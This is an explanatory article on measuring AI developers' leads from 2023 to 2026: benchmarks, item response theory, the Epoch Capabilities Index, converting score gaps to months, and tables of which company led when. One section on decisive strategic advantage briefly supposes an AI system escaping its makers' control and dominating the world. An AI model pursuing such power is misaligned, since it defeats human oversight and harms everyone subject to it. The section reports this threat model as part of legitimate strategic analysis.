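# How far ahead the leading AI developer has been, 2023–2026, and whether the lead has lasted

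## What a lead in AI is and why its length matters

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap in capability between the developer with the strongest model and the developers behind it, which are said to lag by the same amount. Researchers usually express this gap as a length of time. In early December 2026, for example, the best model that anyone could download scored about as well as the best commercial model had three months earlier. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained on vast quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of American and Chinese companies make the strongest ones.

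The length of a lead matters for commercial decisions, such as whether to pay for the newest model or wait for a cheaper equivalent. It also matters for the much larger question of whether one company or government could get so far ahead in AI that nobody else could restrain it.

### The developers, and what they publish

Three American developers lead in AI. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models on 3 December 2026.

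Meta (owner of Facebook) and xAI (maker of Grok) come behind them. SpaceX has since acquired xAI, so some sources call it "SpaceXAI". The main Chinese followers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM) and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba (maker of Qwen). The American companies do not always rank above the Chinese ones. On the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta of April 2026 scores slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out three days later, though the margins of error overlap.

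These companies differ in whether they publish their models. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes this file, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service, either a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta has no practical way to recall downloaded copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it or switch it off at any time.

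In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls a model open source, rather than just open-weight, only if the release also includes the training data and code, which would let an outsider rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Some licences also set commercial limits. For example, a firm that sells access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue.

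| Developer | Main models | Open-weight or closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Closed, apart from gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Closed, apart from the separate Gemma models |
| Meta | Muse, earlier Llama | Llama and Muse Spark Open are open-weight; Muse Wonder is available through Meta's API |
| xAI | Grok | Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 are closed |
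| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3, R1, V4 | Open-weight |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Open-weight |
| Z.ai | GLM | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Many open-weight; top models such as Qwen3.7-Max are closed |

Companies that release both closed and open-weight models tend to keep the better model closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released the closed GPT-5 two days later, and Epoch AI scores GPT-5 more than nine points higher on its index. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a stronger series through the company's API three days before Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, by contrast, have generally published the weights of their flagships. Comparing closed with open-weight models is therefore close to, but not the same as, comparing American with Chinese developers. The best American open-weight model in early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo,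 was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's count.

### Benchmarks, the frontier and the month as a unit

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed method, that testers give to many models to compare them. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks, listed in its *Open-weight models*, uses 60 photographs of three builds to test whether a model can reason about assembling IKEA furniture. Developers can read a public benchmark's questions and, deliberately or not, train for them. Testers keep a private benchmark's questions secret to prevent this. Because of this difference, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports its nine public and eight private ones separately.

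Once the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen quickly: scores on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Testers then write a harder test, but its scores can't be directly compared with the old ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which covers models back to 2023, sets the best result of each era to 100 and scores every other model against it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines more than 50 benchmarks statistically into one long scale.

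The frontier is the highest measured capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. On an index, it steps up each time a new model takes first place. The score itself means little to anyone who does not work with the index, and Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value, taken alone, an abstract number.

A lead is easier to interpret in time than in points. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on the index Raschka used, which is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Few readers could say whether 31 points is a lot. But an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind. The lag depends on the date chosen. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi's score then stayed the same, so the lag grew by a day every day, as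 it will for any model until its developer releases a better one.

Measuring a lead in months also helps people make decisions. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence, was as capable as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Someone responsible for patching software can plan around that figure, but not around a gap in index points, because the figure is roughly how long an ability stays with a few companies before anyone can run it at home.

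AI does not progress at the same rate every month, so a three-month lead in a fast period can be a larger difference in ability than a six-month lead in a slow one. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

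### Four things people call a lead

So far "lead" has meant a better public model. People also use the word for a better unreleased model, for more computing power, and for more customers or influence. A company can have one of these without the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

A lead in public models is the easiest to establish because outsiders can test the models themselves. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September 2026, followed by four open models. Nearly all published estimates of leads and lags are for public models.

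It is much harder to know what a developer has in its own laboratory. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners in Project Glasswing were using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. A ranking of public models in those weeks would have left it out. Evidence about unreleased models has to come from the developers themselves, their partners, or outside evaluators with early access, and it usually arrives late.

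Computing power, or "compute", is the stock of specialised chips on which developers train and run models. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains the conversion: a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. For December 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates of what the five largest American developers were using:

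| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI has to work from power capacity, financial filings and its own study of data centres. The computing power a developer uses can also differ from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories get. Developers also use only part of their computing power to improve their models. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's went to serving its users. The top laboratories use only a minority of the world's supply. Epoch AI's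 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide.

More compute helps, but it does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 80 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, yet the two have nearly the same ECI score. Epoch AI labels its Grok figure speculative, but an error large enough to erase an 80-fold difference seems unlikely. Moonshot also had the benefit of six more months of public research.

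Which companies lead in attracting customers depends heavily on the measure. American companies are far ahead in revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Both findings can be true because open-weight models are cheap, so heavy use of them produces little revenue, and because OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it. Company accounts, traffic counts and surveys each measure part of commercial influence, and none of them measures capability.

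### The argument that makes the length matter

If leads were only a matter of which company sells the best product, their length would interest mainly investors and customers. The larger concern comes from an argument with three steps:

1. One project builds AI that is clearly stronger than anyone else's.
2. Its lead lasts or grows, because rivals cannot reproduce the work quickly enough or because the AI speeds up the project's own research.
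3. Before anyone catches up, the project uses its AI to gain military, economic or political power that nobody else can check.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The holder may be a company, a state, or the AI system itself if its makers lose control of it. Others have made similar claims. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that AI far beyond human ability will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and treats its development as a race between the United States and China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, which compares the three authors, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust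 military superiority".

The length of a lead matters because the advantage is relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage depends on how far ahead of everyone else the project is, and whether it stays ahead long enough to turn better AI into power. In the online discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could also produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional among technologies.

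The last step also requires a project willing to use its advantage. States have sometimes held back, and people are generally reluctant to bet everything they have on a 50% chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom believes that many of the considerations that restrain people would not apply to an artificial system.

In a rival picture, many AI systems of similar strength exist at once and none can dominate the others. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a version of this at Stanford in 2007, according to a transcript by a member of the same reading group. He imagined a large "ecology" of AI systems and humans living under a common constitution. Humans would probably be too slow to supervise the machines, but the machines could supervise one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules. Some supporters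 of open-weight models now make a related political case. In an August 2026 essay covered in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and offered Meta's open models as part of the remedy.

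## How a difference in scores is turned into months

The argument about decisive advantage depends on how long leads are, but testers can directly observe only scores. To convert scores to months, they place the models on one scale of ability, then find when the frontier was at the follower's current level. Their choices at either step can change the result by several months.

### Placing models on one scale

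Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different exams, since 60% on a hard exam may show more ability than 70% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that addresses this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. When testers apply it to AI, the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

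The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, uses the simplest version. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The fitting program searches for the values of θ and δ that best match the actual passes and failures. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area.

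Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If you divide one model's odds on a task by another model's odds on the same task, the difficulty cancels and only the difference in ability remains. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI rescales θ so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a difference of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed 89% of the time, so 12.5 times the odds does not mean 12.5 times as many tasks solved.

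The factor of 12.5 is a little uncertain because "triple" may be rounded. On a cyber ability scale that CAISI published with its assessment of Kimi K3, a 400-point difference multiplied the odds by 10, so a 200-point difference multiplied them by 3.16. If the DeepSeek evaluation used the same convention, the factor is about 14 instead of 12.5.

Converting an odds ratio into months requires knowing how fast the frontier improved on the same scale. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. So the frontier had taken roughly eight months to multiply its odds by 12.5, which means the odds tripled about every three and a half months.

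### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gives each benchmark a second parameter, a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much the slope matters:

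| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Because the slope differs between benchmarks, the same difference in ECI corresponds to different odds ratios. Eight ECI points multiply the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and by about 5.4 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

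Epoch AI also uses each model's average score on a benchmark, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, explains that many benchmarks publish only averages, and that using averages made it possible to cover many more tests and a wider range of difficulty. A drawback is that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves would double the weight of its questions, even though the models had not changed.

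Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, some from leaderboards that other groups run, and some from developers' reports. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing earns zero and corrects for known errors in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, for example, had an error rate of 43% across its first three tiers. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's best result across settings, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

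The formula would predict the same scores if you added ten to every capability and every difficulty, or if you doubled them all and halved the slopes. Fixing the scale therefore requires choosing values for two models. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and rescales every other model's value to match. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, those two models had raw values of 1.81 and 2.65. OpenAI's o3 had 2.51, which is five-sixths of the way from the lower value to the upper one and so becomes 146.7. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, which includes many more benchmarks, o3 is at 147.1.

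### Why old and new scores do not mix

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. The table compares the scores Epoch AI used to estimate the open-weight gap up to 28 May 2026 with the 1 September scores it used to estimate growth.

| Model | Scores in the gap estimate | Scores on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 |
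| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 151.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 161.7 |

On 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model and GPT-5.5 Pro the best closed one. The earlier fit puts them 7.8 points apart and the later fit 10.7, though neither model had changed. Refitting can also change which models count as past leaders. In the earlier fit, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out two weeks before it. In the later fit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than GPT-5.3 Codex, so it never counted as the leader. Subtracting a score published in May from one published in September can produce an error of two or three points, equivalent to a couple of months, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same fit.

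Ho and colleagues say that one number can't describe a model, but they use one for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a lag on the index is an average over skills in which the true lags may differ. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic concern that AI benchmark data often look quite different from the human test data that IRT was designed for. For instance, CAISI had 35 models in place of students, and many AI models are successive versions of one another.

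These seem like good reasons to distrust small differences, but probably not to discard the scale. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues explained on average about 81% of the variation in results. Their capability scores also closely tracked a separate measure, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

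### The Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index instead combines benchmark results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights that people choose. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight in July 2026, and that the index did not account for how hard each benchmark was. The article treats the index as a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general capability.

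Another drawback of the Intelligence Index for measuring lags is that the firm changes its set of tests between versions. Raschka therefore used the firm's separate Progress Index to compare models from 2024 to 2026 on a common scale.

A scale with a ceiling also compresses differences near the top, so a point there represents more progress than a point in the middle. To correct for this, scaling01 stretched the Intelligence Index with the inverse of the logistic function before using it to predict ECI scores. This correction cut the average error by 37%. The predicted score for Kimi K3 was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0, and its score in Epoch AI's September data was 157.3. The two indices evidently measure something similar, but the interval covers about half a year of progress.

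### Reading a date off the scale

People use "gap" for two lengths of time. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Testers can measure a backward-looking lag because both ends are in the past, while a forward-looking lag is always a forecast. Almost all published figures are backward-looking.

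Epoch AI calculated its lag for open-weight models separately for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, in three steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since then.

It then averaged the results. For 28 May, for example, the September scores put Kimi K2.6 at 151.0. The frontier had stood at 150.3, the score of GPT-5 Pro, until Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November 2025. If we ignore uncertainty, the frontier was last no better than Kimi K2.6 on 17 November, 192 days before 28 May, which is a lag of 6.3 months.

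Epoch AI uses a technique called the bootstrap to judge whether one model is significantly ahead of another. It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, allowing repeats, refits the whole index, and does this many times. The spread of the results shows how much each model's index score might change with slightly different benchmark data. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. Epoch AI compares the two models within each sample, so errors that move both scores together cancel out.

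Suppose Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, but failed it against GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released on 5 February 2026. The matching date would move forward to 4 February, and the lag would shrink from 192 days to 113.

The average lag Epoch AI found over the whole period was four months under the 5% rule and six months when the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The 5% rule favors the follower, since a model that loses in 94 samples out of 100 still counts as level. It also produces shorter lags when benchmarks are noisier, because the noise makes it harder to show that the leader is better. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago the frontier was probably at the follower's level, while four months is closer to the shortest lag plausible given the data.

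### Other ways to find the date

A simpler method is to find the two frontier models that scored just below and just above the follower. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Those models were 5.29 and 4.37 months old, so the lag was between those two figures. By September, Kimi K3's score had risen by almost two points but still fell between the same two models, so the range did not change.

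Some analysts compare the follower with only one neighbouring model. Raschka uses the first closed model that matched or beat the follower, which gives the shorter estimate of the gap. CAISI (2026) named GPT-5.2 as the American model that GLM-5.2 most resembled. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so that comparison implies a gap of about six months.

Trend lines use more of the data. The analyst draws one line through the leaders' record-setting models and another through the followers', then measures the horizontal distance between them. For Kimi K3 this gave 6.08 months, longer than either end of the bracket. Fitting a line reduces the effect of chance in release dates, but it also averages out a real leap by the follower, and scaling01 concedes that this could be unfair to Kimi K3. It would take several more releases to tell whether the model was a lucky outlier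 or the start of a faster trend. CAISI also fits trend lines to its scale.

A fourth method, the threshold clock, needs no combined index. An analyst sets thresholds on a benchmark, usually every five percentage points. A clock for each threshold starts when the first closed model passes it and stops when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so those clocks ran for 130 days, or 4.3 months.

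The analyst then has to decide whether to assign the 4.3 months to September 2024, when the clock started, or to January 2025, when it stopped. Using the start date shows how long the leader's new advantage would last. But for the most recent dates, it leaves out every clock that is still running, including all the longest delays, so the present lag looks too short. Using the stop date avoids this problem and makes the result backward-looking, but it can produce some surprisingly long lags. An open-weight model that jumps from 25% to 45% on a benchmark stops four clocks at once, and the one for 30% may have been running for much longer than the one for 45%.

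Threshold clocks also depend on which models were tested. If a benchmark's owners never ran the open-weight model that would have passed a threshold first, the gap is measured to a later model's pass and comes out too long. An analyst has to judge, for each threshold, whether any missing model would have changed the result.

### Lucky scores and irregular releases

Even with complete data, the first model to pass a threshold is likely to have benefited from measurement error, a form of the winner's curse. If ten closed models each have a true ability of 48% on a benchmark, and each is measured with a typical error of two percentage points, the chance that at least one scores 50% or more is about 82%. With only two open-weight models of the same ability, the chance is 29%. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so the measured lag tends to start too early and be too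 long. An index has a milder version of this problem, because its frontier is the highest of many uncertain scores.

Release dates cause another distortion. Every follower's lag falls on the day it releases a model and then grows until its next release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did. A follower that releases a model every 90 days, and is 60 days behind each time, has a lag that grows from 60 to 150 days and averages 105. Raschka's figures measure the lag on release days, when it is lowest, whereas Epoch AI's daily average also includes the days between releases. The two would not be directly comparable even if they used the same index.

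The backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect how far ahead the leader has moved. If Anthropic released a model tomorrow that was 20 ECI points better than anything before it, the date when the frontier passed Kimi K3's level would stay the same, and so would Kimi K3's lag. Only the score gap would grow. Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at about 161 on the ECI, was a smaller example. Including it didn't change Kimi K3's bracket, because Kimi K3 scored far below it. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about a sudden breakaway, and a reason to look at the score gap alongside the lag.

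### Eight points at fourteen points a year

A quick way to turn a score gap into time is to divide it by the rate at which the top score rises. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 ECI points in the first five months of 2026. It also fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which gives a rate of 14 points a year.

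8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or about 6.9 months

The result, 6.9 months, is well above the published four months, mainly because the division uses best estimates and doesn't account for statistical significance. It is closer to the published six months, and compatible with it, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap was 7 to 11 points, or 6.0 to 9.4 months at the same speed.

The division also assumes that the frontier moved at its average speed during the months being measured. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose at about 13 points a year on the earlier set of scores and 16.5 on the September set. At those rates, an eight-point difference equals 7.3 or 5.8 months. Because the choice of scores alone can change the result by 1.5 months, a one-month difference between two published estimates matters little.

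The assumed rate of progress matters far more over longer periods. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, the same 8-point gap would be 16 months. Epoch AI also warns in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check as it has in programming and mathematics. If so, the same gap in scores would mean a longer lag on those tasks.

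A forward-looking lag is calculated from the follower's rate of progress. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it needs 9.6 months to cover the 8 points, although the leader covered them in 6.9. In one such projection, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The 90% range was about 9 to 14 months, not counting any uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own estimated score. The comparable backward-looking figure was about six months, so a headline that gives "the gap" without specifying whether it is forward-looking or backward-looking could be off by nearly a factor of two.

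A score gap can also be converted into task length. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model could complete in half of its attempts. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long at the same success rate.

### Why a percentage gap is not a length of time

News reports often give the distance between models as a percentage. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 2.7%. But a percentage difference between two ratings is meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, and most capability scales don't have one. On the September scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7% ahead of Kimi K2.6, at 161.7 against 151.0. If Epoch AI had set its anchors at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the models would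 have scored 61.7 and 51.0, and the lead would have been 21%. Leaderboards based on people's votes usually use Elo ratings, as chess does, and the zero point of an Elo scale is just as arbitrary.

Scores on a single benchmark have a natural zero, but the amount of progress that each percentage point represents varies. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark, where both were close to full marks, and by 33 on a set of abstract puzzles.

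Under the ECI formula, the same difference in scores can convert to very different lengths of time. If the frontier is moving at 14 ECI points a year, a lead of 2.7 percentage points is worth about two weeks on ARC-AGI when the scores are 52.7% and 50%, but about a year on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, when the scores are 98.7% and 96%.

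## How long any one developer has stayed in first place

Applied to the leading companies themselves, these methods show one lead of about a year, held by OpenAI's GPT-4, and much shorter ones since.

### GPT-4's year in front

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. No model scored higher on the ECI until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, 352 days later. Epoch AI doesn't score models from before 2023, so it can't rule out longer leads in earlier years, though it thinks they are unlikely.

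OpenAI did not improve on GPT-4 during that year either. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, OpenAI's June 2023 revision scores about four points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scores about the same as the original. The best 2023 model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scores 121.1. Non-reasoning models were improving by 6 points a year, so that gap was equal to about ten months of progress.

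GPT-4's lead ended less clearly than the 352-day count suggests. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, far inside the margin of error. The first model whose 90% range lies wholly above GPT-4's is o1-mini, also made by OpenAI and released in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4.

*OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) described the annual State of AI report by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report found that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks, and that OpenAI kept an edge only in reasoning, with its new o1 series. But by the end of 2024, o1 was 7.5 ECI points ahead of any other company's model.

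### Seventeen leading models, nine changes of company

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that no model since GPT-4 had led for as long as GPT-4 did. It counted 17 later leaders, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and o1-mini led for 96.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch AI was counting models, and a company that replaces its own best model keeps the lead. The September scores also give 17 leaders after GPT-4, and OpenAI overtook itself in eight of those cases. Only nine passed the lead to a different company:

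| Company in front | From | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
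| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | about 90 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |

Between the day GPT-4 lost first place and 9 June 2026, OpenAI led 80% of the time, in runs of up to seven months. Google led twice, for about three weeks each time.

Some of these changes rest on very small differences. On the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI had not lost the lead. On the September scores, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. Epoch AI ranks models by their best estimates and says that several stays in first place would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. As a rough check, counting a new leader only when it scores at least three points above the last one counted reduces the 17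 changes to eight. The lead then moves between companies only twice, to Anthropic in June 2024 and back to OpenAI that September. Gemini 3 Pro misses the three-point bar by about a quarter of a point, so a slightly lower bar would put Google on the list.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for first place on the index since June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first on the ECI with 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two tied on both its Intelligence Index and its index of coding agents. On the Intelligence Index, Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1.

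By 23 October, Epoch AI rated Astra at 169, level with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5. Its estimate for the same Astra model had risen from 166, and Fable 5.1 had also moved up, to 166. That month, the two companies' best models did about equally well on 11 tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, but none of the models tested reliably met its standards.

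Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had scored a record 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous best. That gap equals a little over four months of progress at the frontier's average speed, and the score was near the top of the range that Epoch AI's September trend line allowed for that date. Anthropic held this lead for about a week. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and on 17 November Epoch AI found the two models roughly level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the ECI.

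Other testers ranked the models in different orders. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Two companies seem to have shared first place at the start of December 2026, and which one led a given ranking probably depended on the choice of tasks.

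### Who leads in which field

Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI for single fields. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 170. GPT-6 Astra set a record with that score in September. In software engineering, however, Lee found that it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, even though it led overall. OpenAI's weakness there may have persisted into the next version, since Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering despite ranking it first across all fields. The September tie on Artificial Analysis's coding index is a reason to be cautious about the size of this weakness.

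Leads within a field also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Three months later, OpenAI held the mathematics record.

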